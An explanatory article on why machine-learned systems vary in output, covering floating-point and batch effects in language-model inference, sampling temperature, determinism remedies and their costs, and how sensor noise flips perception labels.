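# Why learned systems give varying outputs, and how small input noise can grow under stress

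## What does it mean to call a learned system statistical?

A learned system is a model fitted to examples, together with the sensors, software and controls around it. Driver-assistance cameras, robot controllers and chatbots are examples. People often call such systems "statistical", which makes two claims. The first is that nobody can show that the model gives the right answer in every case, so its makers report how often it was right in the cases they tested. The second is that the output may change when the system runs again on what looks like the same task. These claims are independent, because a model that errs in one of a hundred cases may still give the same hundred answers every time.

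### Written rules and fitted models

An emergency brake might follow a hand-written rule to brake if the measured distance to an obstacle is under 10 metres. A programmer chose the number, anyone can read it in the code, and a tester knows to test carefully at 9.9 and 10.1 metres. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes programs built from human-readable rules as "procedural AI" and treats them as "just software" for testing purposes.

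A distance rule cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, and it is very hard to write a rule that does so from pixel values. Engineers therefore fit a classifier. They collect many images that people have labelled "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "empty road", and set up a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters the formula as a list of brightness values. The formula multiplies these by weights, adds the products, passes the sums through further layers of the same kind, and produces one number, called a score, for each label.

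At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. The training program compares the scores for an image with the label a person gave it, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with more images. The engineers stop training when the error is low enough on images kept out of training. The result is a frozen model, a trained model whose weights no longer change in use. It produces a score per label for each new image, and the surrounding software picks the label with the highest score. A language model works the same way, but the choice is made one token at a time, where tokens are the words and word fragments from which it builds a text.

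Nothing in the finished formula corresponds to the "10 metres" in the written rule. The Department of Defense guidebook says that some vision models have hundreds of millions of weights and some language models have billions, and that these weights generally have no straightforward interpretation. A reviewer cannot tell from the weights what the system will classify as a pedestrian, and so has to test it.

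### Correctness as a frequency

The clearest account of what such tests measure comes from aviation. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a frozen model f as a sum over all the inputs x that it might meet:

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · P(x)

Here wrong(x) is 1 if the model gives an incorrect answer for x and 0 if it gives the correct one, while P(x) is the share of all inputs that x makes up in the long run. wrong(x) involves no chance, because the model is either always right or always wrong about a given image. All the probability comes from P(x), which depends on what happens to be in front of the camera.

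Suppose a model could encounter only 1,000 different images on a road, all equally common, and it misreads ten of them. Its failure probability is 1 percent. If each of those ten images becomes five times as common as each of the other 990 during a foggy month, the failure probability rises to 50 in 1,040, or 4.8 percent, even though the model's weights and its answer to each image haven't changed. An accuracy figure therefore depends on both the model and how often each input occurs. Pai similarly cautions that the failure probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

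Even with a stable supply of inputs, measuring the error rate precisely takes many samples. Pai gives the example of an aircraft braking aid that uses a model to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. Suppose the engineers want the measured error rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with at most one chance in a thousand that it is not. Under a standard bound, which Pai acknowledges is pessimistic, they need 26,393 independent test samples. That number grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples it.

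### Why determinism gives neither predictability nor safety

With its weights fixed, a model is a mathematical function, so the same input always gives the same output. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a deterministic system as one with this property. On a real computer, the output may also depend on what else the machine is doing. It is therefore safer to define a system as deterministic if it gives the same output whenever every input, including the state of the machine, is the same.

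This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. EASA defines predictability separately, as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state, and lists missing information and excessive complexity as limits on it. A large neural network is so complex that, in general, the only way to learn its answer for a new image is to run it.

Determinism also covers only identical inputs, and a camera rarely delivers the same image twice. An engineer would like stability, which the same EASA glossary defines to mean that if two inputs differ by less than some small amount δ, their outputs differ by less than some small amount ε. A deterministic function need not be stable. The Department of Defense guidebook describes models in which very small input changes produce sharply different outputs. It calls the result "practical irreproducibility", because testers cannot recreate the input closely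 enough to get the same answer, even though the model has not changed.

The written rule has this weakness too, but only near 10 metres, and everyone knows that. If an obstacle is 10.02 metres away and the sensor is off by a few centimetres, the brake will sometimes engage and sometimes not. Engineers also know where the behaviour of many physical systems changes abruptly; the guidebook's example is flight near the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, no theory predicts where such points lie for most learned models, and they can occur intermittently across the whole range of inputs, including well away from its edges.

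Deterministic errors matter for safety because they repeat. A model that misreads an image once will misread it every time, and so will its copy in every other vehicle of the fleet. In Pai's sign detector, for example, the model may miss a sign in one image out of ten, and the software around it confirms a sign when at least six of twelve successive images contain a detection. If the misses were independent, seven or more of them would occur in about 5 of every 100,000 encounters, well within the target of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. But successive frames from one camera look much alike, and a deterministic model gives identical frames identical answers. If all twelve frames were identical, the system would miss the sign one time in ten.

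Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption fails for video, and uses it only to set the requirement. Pai insists that engineers verify the component on realistic, correlated images. This approach is defensible, though it leaves the hard part, verification, to the testers.

### Two usages of "deterministic"

Engineers who call neural networks deterministic mean the frozen function, with its weights fixed. Pai uses the word this way, as do Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, who add that the procedure that produced the function is not deterministic. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), written for certification specialists in the car, aircraft and rail industries, applies the phrase "fundamentally stochastic" to machine-learning algorithms "based on learning". The phrase fits the training procedure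 well but is a poor description of the frozen model.

Other writers have the deployed system in mind. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues start from the observation that chatbots often give varying answers even when users fix every setting they can control. They say this happens because the arithmetic involves rounding and parallel processors carry it out in varying order, which creates tiny differences that the network amplifies.

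*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how a language-model server can be deterministic while its users see run-to-run variation, meaning different outputs when they repeat the same request. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server can return exactly the same outputs. But other people's requests affect how the server carries out its arithmetic. The operator can count those requests as part of the input, while a single user neither sees nor controls them.

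Karelin and colleagues go further and call the indeterminism intrinsic to these models, which seems too strong. They acknowledge that deterministic algorithms exist and are usually just slower. Thinking Machines also multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and got bitwise identical results each time. Operators mostly accept the variation because removing it makes the models slower.

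Cooper and colleagues reserve "stochastic" for variation that obeys the laws of probability, as a dice throw does. Variation that comes from how software and hardware happen to execute a program need not obey those laws. A tester can measure how often such variation occurs, but the rate is not guaranteed to stay the same.

Variation can enter a learned system in four places:

- The input changes when a sensor adds noise, the light shifts or a user words the same request differently.
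- The arithmetic changes when the computer rounds its numbers or orders its additions differently, for instance because a server has processed the request in a larger batch.
- Deliberate random sampling changes the output when the software draws the next token by lot, weighted by the scores, instead of taking the top one.
- Training changes the model itself, because a different random starting point leads to different weights, and Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report that even formally proven resistance to small input changes varies widely between models that differ in this way.

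Training is over once the engineers freeze the model, so it can explain why two models give different answers but not why a single frozen model does.

### Score margins and flips

Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "cyclist", so the software reports a pedestrian. The score margin is the gap between the score of the chosen output and that of the runner-up, here 0.02. A perturbation is a small change in an input, an internal number or an action. If a perturbation moves 0.005 from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", the scores become 0.505 and 0.495, and the software still reports a pedestrian. If it moves 0.015, the scores become 0.495 and 0.505, and the software reports a cyclist. This is called a flip, a change in the chosen output caused by a perturbation large enough to overcome the score margin. If the original scores had been 0.95 and 0.05, neither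 perturbation would have changed the output.

Whether a perturbation has exceeded the gap between the two leading candidates depends on how far it closes that gap. A disturbance that lowers both scores equally doesn't change their order. Moving 0.015 from the leading candidate to the runner-up closes the gap by 0.03, which is enough to reverse a lead of 0.02.

Language models provide evidence for the rule. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the highest-scoring next token. Depending on the model and the test, 49 to 100 percent of the prompts produced different texts. Whether the chosen token changed at a given step depended mainly on the gap between the top two tokens' scores, relative to how much switching formats changed that gap. The error accumulated through 22 layers did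 not distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it stayed the same.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes an attempt to train wider margins into a model by penalizing any gap smaller than twice a measured level of arithmetic noise. The doubling makes sense because noise can raise one score while lowering its rival. Some flips remained after training, with a median gap of 0.125 in raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities. With only two candidates, that gap gives probabilities of about 53% and 47%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the gap between the top two tokens is often minimal in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

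A margin measures how easily an answer changes, not whether the answer is right. A model can assign a probability of 0.95 to "cyclist" when shown a pedestrian, and that mistake is then very stable. A change in the answer can also correct an error.

### Bias, variance and stress

A system's error consists of bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Suppose an obstacle is 10 metres away. One system estimates 12 metres every time, and another estimates 8 metres on half its runs and 12 on the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first system's error is all bias, while the second's is all variance because its estimates average exactly 10. Averaging several runs would reduce the second system's error but not the first's. A deterministic system that receives exactly the same input again has no variance, so any error it makes on that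 input is bias.

This usage follows *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which holds one model fixed and typically runs each question at least 30 times, with fresh random draws. Older textbooks define variance as how much the answer would change if the model were trained again, and EASA still defines it that way, as error from sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training set. The two quantities can differ greatly for the same model, so a reported "variance" means little unless the reader knows whether the sampling or the training was repeated.

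Stress means conditions worse than those of ordinary testing. The relevant kinds are stronger noise, unfamiliar scenes, harder or longer tasks, heavier load on the computer, and less time to respond. EASA's "adverse conditions" overlap with this list. They include rare cases, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs altered by an attacker, but not load or time pressure. Different kinds of stress can affect different quantities. Stronger noise makes the perturbation larger, an unfamiliar scene may give the model a smaller initial margin, and a longer task gives more chances for a flip.

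## Why can the same model answer the same input differently?

A language model with fixed weights can answer the same prompt differently for two unrelated reasons. The software may pick each token at random, and the model's scores for possible tokens may differ in their last digits because the server added the same numbers in a different order. Users can sometimes turn off the random selection, but they have almost no control over the order of addition.

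### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which s(i) is the score of token i and T is a setting known as the temperature:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the results add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens matter, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

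| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly, but the ranking stays the same. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, two runs would pick the same token with a probability of 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or 51 percent. They would agree on ten such choices in a row only about once in 800 attempts.

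Developers want this variation because it makes text less repetitive and can make answers more accurate. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mathematics problems, where drawing several solutions and taking the most common answer raises the success rate considerably.

As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-scoring token's probability approaches 100 percent. At zero, the software skips the random draw and picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Identical scores must then produce identical text. In practice, greedy decoding removes most but not all of the variation. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, the remaining variation affects only a handful of questions on which two answers are almost tied, while sampling can change any answer with a probability below 100 percent.

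Some services no longer let users request greedy decoding. OpenRouter warns developers in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores any temperature they set. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ignores it too. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, sent R1 the same prompt twice with the temperature at zero. Both runs reached the same correct answer, but their derivations differed token by token. Where a setting of zero does take effect, providers still don't promise identical results. Anthropic warns in its *Glossary* that outputs "will not be fully deterministic" even then.

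### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A machine that keeps three digits can store 1,000 and 1,010 but nothing in between. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order in which the machine adds the numbers.

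Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which are coarse enough that the order of addition can change the result. The common format BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the total rounds back to 1, and it rounds back to 1 again after 0.0027 is added. In the 32-bit format FP32, whose steps near 1 are 65,536 times finer, both orders give the same result.

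Using more digits reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero and added them in 10,000 random orders on an ordinary computer. The program returned 102 different totals, all tiny. Each score in a language model depends on long chains of sums with thousands of terms, so the order of addition can affect the result in many places.

### How other people's requests change the text

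Because of rounding, the order in which numbers are added affects the total. The usual explanation for why that order changes from one run to the next is parallel threads. A graphics processor has many cores working at once, and if each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes (an operation called an atomic add), the order depends on which cores finish first.

Thinking Machines rejects this account because the computation that turns a prompt into scores typically uses no atomic adds. There are usually enough sums to keep every core busy computing whole ones by itself. When several cores share one sum, the software can combine their parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. This is why the company got the same result all thousand times it repeated one large multiplication.

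The company traces the variation to the batch instead:

1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, so the load on the server sets the size of the batch.
2. The batch size determines how the software divides up the sums. In a large batch, each core can handle whole sums alone. In a small one many cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial totals at the end.
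3. The new grouping changes the rounding, and the scores come out slightly different in their last digits.
4. If the two leading tokens are almost level, this difference can reverse their order and cause a flip.
5. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so from there on the model is continuing a different text.

Thinking Machines demonstrated the second and third steps by multiplying one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the top row of a block of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the top row's results, but those results differed by up to 1,669 between the two versions. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each. Repeating either version gave the same results every time.

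The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight. Since only eight responses diverged there, most of the 80 versions must have come from later splits.

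The company then replaced the kernels, the programs that carry out the sums, with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. Since only the order of addition had changed, it must have caused the variation on this server. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 with an improved version of one kernel.

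It does not hold for every server, though. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 processor, with greedy decoding and no other request in the batch, and still got different texts. The cause was the default program for attention, the operation in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. When they disabled that program, every run matched. At the 280th token, one score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the next lower number that the BF16 format can represent, and this reversed the order of two candidates.

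### Rare flips and divergent texts

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the same requests processed in batches of various sizes with a fixed reference computation. Across five open models and three tests of mathematics and programming, just 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps produced a different token, counting only the steps before the two texts diverged.

However, a long answer has many steps, and a flip can occur at any of them. At the rate of 0.48 percent per token that they measured for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, a 500-token answer would have only a 9 percent chance of containing no flips, if flips were independent. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested software that detects and corrects such flips in *LLM-42*, and found that more than half of requests needed no correction, so flips were either rarer in their setting or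 concentrated in certain texts.

The same team ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second, and compared the texts. The two versions typically began with hundreds of identical tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch that matched position by position. That measure exaggerates the disagreement, because one extra word shifts everything after it, and the two texts may still make the same points.

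The difference between two runs seems to stay small until a near-tie, and to grow only once the texts contain different words. Chu and colleagues tracked the numbers that a model stores about each token it has processed, and found that the deviation from the reference stayed level until the first flip. It then jumped, by a factor of about 41 in one of the two sets of stored numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. This is evidence against the explanation from Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the splits to rounding errors that accumulate as the text grows.

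Rounding also moves the probabilities most when tokens are nearly tied. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports the largest effect on probabilities between 10 and 90 percent, which follows from the softmax formula. Changing one token's score by 0.125 moves its probability by about 3 percentage points if it starts at 50 percent, but by only about a tenth of a point if it starts at 99 percent.

### Effects on test results

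A flip matters little if both texts reach the same answer. To find out how often the answers differ, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Each model received the same prompts in every setting. For each model and test, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings.

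The largest variation was 9.15 percentage points, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. The same model varied by 5.74 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, and by zero in FP32. Two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points in BF16.

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.33 points and a standard deviation of 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model varied by 1.04 points. Small tests make the effect on accuracy look dramatic. The effect on the text does not depend on test size and was large. In BF16, more than 90 percent of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point between settings, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The reasoning model's answers to the AIME questions also varied in length, with an average standard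 deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one point where the texts from two runs diverge. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" led with 46.65 percent to 46.64 for "know". The first run's lead of almost six percentage points is a difference of only 0.125 in raw scores, the same single BF16 step as in the H100 example. One rounding can therefore erase it.

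The variation persists when answers are sampled, but averaging over many samples can hide it. When the team sampled 16 answers to each AIME question and averaged the results, the reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 varied by 1.72 points between settings. With 64 answers, it varied by only 0.37 points. Accuracy in FP32 varied more, by 0.74 points, with 64 answers, which suggests that the remaining variation came mostly from random sampling.

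For software that acts on a model's output, a single changed token may matter more than an average, because it can change what the software does and not just the wording. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 tasks in which it had to call a function in another program. Two of the calls changed when they grouped the requests into batches differently, though that count is too small to generalize from.

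### Whether heavier load adds noise

If batches cause the variation, a busier server might be expected to produce more of it. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026), Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this directly by running text sequences through a small model alone, alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs never differed. Between the solo and batched runs, 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 percent) flipped.

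Of the 1,405 steps where the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart, 62 (4.4 percent) flipped. None of the other 31,235 steps did. Batching changed the gap between the top two scores by at most 0.086, so it could not flip a step with a wider gap.

Varying the batch size from 2 to 64 changed the typical size of the perturbation by only 3 percent. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, presumably because the software used the same order of addition for all three. The number format mattered far more. The smallest perturbation was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. On one processor, this meant 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

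A heavier load therefore changes how the arithmetic is done but does not necessarily add noise. Yuan and colleagues found somewhat more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches. On this evidence, a server whose load varies between 2 and 40 requests should give less repeatable answers than one that is always full.

Load can still affect how often texts differ. Qi and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and changed only the other requests in the batch. Servers often pad short requests to the length of the longest one, so a long request changes the shape of the calculation for the others. In a test with one model split over two processors, repeated runs always agreed when the request was alone, but agreement between pairs of runs fell to 72 percent with two requests in the batch, 44 percent with four and 22 percent with eight. More requests meant more possible arrangements, which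 gave two runs more chances to diverge even if each perturbation was no larger.

Variation also doesn't change smoothly with load. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, sequences of 512 tokens showed no perturbation at any of three batch sizes. With 384 tokens, there was none in batches of 32, but more than half of the steps shifted in batches of 8 or 16. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was repeatable.

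### Training the model to be more decisive

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, one with their penalty for small gaps and one without it. With the penalty, flips fell from 197 to 128, a 35 percent reduction, and the share of answers that diverged between a solo and a batched run fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent.

This lowered the model's accuracy from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. Using a quarter of the penalty margin lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a loss small enough to be chance, but prevented only 20 flips. Increasing the margins further made the model much worse at predicting text. The larger margins also did not carry over to other material, and a model trained on mathematics problems was no more repeatable when it wrote code.

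The remaining flips happened at gaps as wide as before, because training changes how often the model comes close to a tie but does not affect the rounding. The experiment used a model with half a billion weights, far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact trade-off may differ in other models. The limit on what training can do should be the same, since it comes from the hardware and the number format.

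### Remedies and their prices

Batch-invariant kernels remove the cause by dividing every sum the same way whatever the load. In the attention operation, ordinary software might split 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250, but use a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version always cuts pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. This leaves some cores with less work and slows every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the total fell to 415.

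With 32-bit arithmetic, the order of addition can still vary, but its effect is so small that it rarely reverses a ranking. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. Up to 3.4 percent of answers still diverged with this method.

Selective rechecking keeps the fast arithmetic and corrects the flips it causes. Gond and colleagues' server generates tokens as usual, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed shape, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it. Chu and colleagues recheck only the steps where the two highest scores are close. They set the threshold for "close" by trial on a set of mathematics problems. It also worked on three other sets, but it isn't guaranteed to catch every flip.

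A fourth approach fixes the shape of the batch without changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads each stage of the calculation to a repeatable shape. Qi and colleagues reserve a fixed amount of space for each request, so the lengths of the other requests in the batch no longer matter. Their figures appear below with those of LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes SGLang's batch-invariant mode. SGLang and vLLM are open-source programs for running language models on servers.

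| Remedy | Measured price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 34% more time on average in SGLang (LMSYS); more than double the time in vLLM (Qi and colleagues) | Slows every request in the batch |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Twice the memory and time of BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) | A few texts still diverge |
| Rechecking near-ties | Repeats 15 to 19% of steps for two ordinary models, 50% for a reasoning model (Chu and colleagues) | Needs a tested threshold for each model |
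| Fixed batch shape | 5 to 7% more time in vLLM (Qi and colleagues) | Holds for one batch size and one hardware setup |

These slowdown figures come from tests on different processors and workloads, so they rank the remedies only roughly. LMSYS, for instance, timed 256 requests, while Qi and colleagues processed four at a time. The remedy with the smallest slowdown also applies to the narrowest range of conditions, because changing the processor or the batch size may change the text.

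By late 2026, anyone who runs an open model can get repeatable output, but has to turn it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page describes the feature as a beta that operators enable with a setting. It works on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and the developers have checked it on several dozen models, including large ones from DeepSeek and OpenAI. vLLM Ascend's *Batch Invariance* page covers some of Huawei's chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page also lists the mode as off by default, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model from the start.

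Large models pose a further difficulty because they run on several processors, and the processors also have to add up their partial results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that ordinary batch-invariant kernels don't ensure the same output when the number of processors changes.

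Customers of hosted services have fewer options. *GYROval* (2026) finds that these services do not guarantee deterministic output. Cohere comes closest, telling developers that consecutive requests with the same seed, the number that starts the random draw, will produce the same tokens, though model updates may invalidate the seed. *Forty Questions* cites a study in which researchers resent identical requests to shared services the next day, and the answers agreed at a rate of only 0.78.

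### Repeatable output can still be wrong

Joshi and colleagues argue that pursuing identical output is a mistake, because a language model represents a range of possible answers and a single repeatable answer hides the model's uncertainty. If a model gives a dangerous reply to some request 5 percent of the time when it samples, a tester using greedy decoding may never see that reply, however often they repeat the test. They report that testing with one greedy answer per prompt systematically underestimates such rare failures.

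This is a good argument against judging a model by its greedy answers, but a weak one against repeatable arithmetic, because sampled answers can also be repeatable. LMSYS offers repeatable sampling at temperatures above zero. The software adds a pseudo-random number to each score and takes the highest total, and these numbers depend only on the input and the seed. A tester can use 100 seeds to see 100 different answers, then reproduce any of them exactly.

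Greedy decoding can also turn variance into bias. If a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 60 percent and the right one 40 percent, sampling produces the right answer in about two runs out of five, while greedy decoding gives the wrong one every time. Because the wrong answer is consistent, a user can't detect the error by asking again.

Repeatable arithmetic also does not widen a narrow margin between two candidate words. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. Batch-invariant kernels would make it choose "eggs" every time for that exact prompt. But if the user writes "flour, sugar, and" instead, a very small change in the scores is enough to make the model choose "butter".

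## How can a little sensor noise change what a system perceives?

A perception system's output can change from one frame to the next, even when its arithmetic is repeatable and nothing in the scene has moved, because sensor noise alters its input.

### From light to label

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands beside the road at dusk, some way ahead of a car. The path from the coat to the car's reaction has six stages:

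1. The camera's sensor turns light into electric charge. Light arrives as separate photons, so a pixel that collects 100 photons on average will vary by about 10 from one frame to the next, and heat adds stray charge. A dead pixel always gives the same reading, and glare can swamp a whole patch of the image.
2. A converter turns the charge into a whole number, which rounds it. A bit error at this stage can make a dark pixel white.
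3. Software crops, resizes and often compresses the image. An object may land one pixel further left than in the previous frame, and compression leaves faint artefacts.
4. The model turns the pixel values into candidate boxes, each with scores for the possible labels.
5. A threshold discards boxes whose score is too low.
6. Tracking software links the remaining boxes across frames and passes them on to the software that decides whether to brake.

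Researchers imitate these faults by adding artificial ones to clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, use Gaussian noise for low light, shot noise for the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise for bit errors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition in moving cars, lists motion blur, oncoming headlights, partly hidden signs and rolling shutter as further disturbances in driving. Rolling shutter distorts the image because the camera reads it line by line while the scene moves.

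A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts a point by 15 centimetres. Echoes can also be too weak to register, and pulses can interfere with each other (crosstalk). *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes tests with such faults and with hardware losses, including a lidar reduced from 32 beams to 16, 8, 4 or 1.

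Cars that use both cameras and lidar also have to match each image to a lidar sweep from the same moment. In the real recordings of *CATS-V2V* (2025), matching by timestamp left the centres of objects about 62 pixels apart on average, and a more careful method left them 50 pixels apart. A cyclist can therefore appear in different places in the image and the lidar sweep even when both sensors are working perfectly.

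### The chance of a flip

An image with a thousand pixel values is a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the two highest scores are equal. The distance m from the image to the nearest point on that boundary is the size of the smallest change that would alter the label.

Over short distances the boundary is roughly flat. Noise that moves the image parallel to it changes many pixels but not the label, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. If that part follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the label flips whenever it exceeds m:

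P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The distance m is the score margin divided by the rate at which that margin shrinks as the image moves towards the boundary. A wide margin that shrinks quickly therefore gives little protection against noise.

If m = 3 and s = 1, Φ(−3) is 0.00135, so the software reports the wrong label in 0.135 percent of frames. At ten frames a second, that is one flip every 741 frames, or about every 74 seconds.

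The 74-second figure assumes that noise is independent from frame to frame. Photon noise nearly meets this condition, but glare may last for seconds and a dead pixel is permanent. Suppose each disturbance lasted ten frames before another replaced it. The software would still get 0.135 percent of frames wrong, but the errors would come in bursts of ten, about 12 minutes apart. Pai's sign detector, which needs six detections in twelve frames, would tolerate an isolated flip but could miss a sign during such a burst.

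The formula has other limits. The distance m changes as the car moves, and a strongly curved boundary can lie closer in some directions than a flat one would. Noise from rain and glare may not follow a bell curve, in which case Φ gives the wrong probability.

### Random noise and the worst small change

Because images have so many dimensions, random noise is mostly harmless, while a tiny, carefully chosen change can alter the label. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value produces noise with a total length of about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, but its standard deviation in any single direction is still only 0.1.

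Suppose 1 percent of the noisy copies get the wrong label. Turning the flip formula round gives the distance to the boundary:

m = −s · Φ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23

A wrongly labelled image lies only 0.23 away, even though random changes of length 5.54 leave the label unchanged 99 times out of 100. A random change of length 0.23 would typically have a component of about 0.004 towards the boundary, so it would almost never change the label.

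Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already proved the general rule in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). If the boundary is flat or only slightly curved, a random change has to be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case one to cross it, where d is the number of dimensions. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, √d is 388. They also considered a mixed case, in which someone picks k dimensions at random and then finds the worst change within them. The factor then falls to √(d/k), which is 10 when k is 1 percent of d.

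Many real disturbances are correlated across pixels. Glare brightens a whole region at once, and a camera shift moves every edge together. Such changes may point towards the boundary much more or much less than independent noise does, and the √d rule does not determine which. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to rounding errors and correlated noise.

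Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1 percent of noisy copies got the wrong label, then searched for the nearest wrongly labelled image. Most distances were close to the prediction, but single images can deviate a lot. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, a first search found one at 0.189, and a broader search found one at 0.024.

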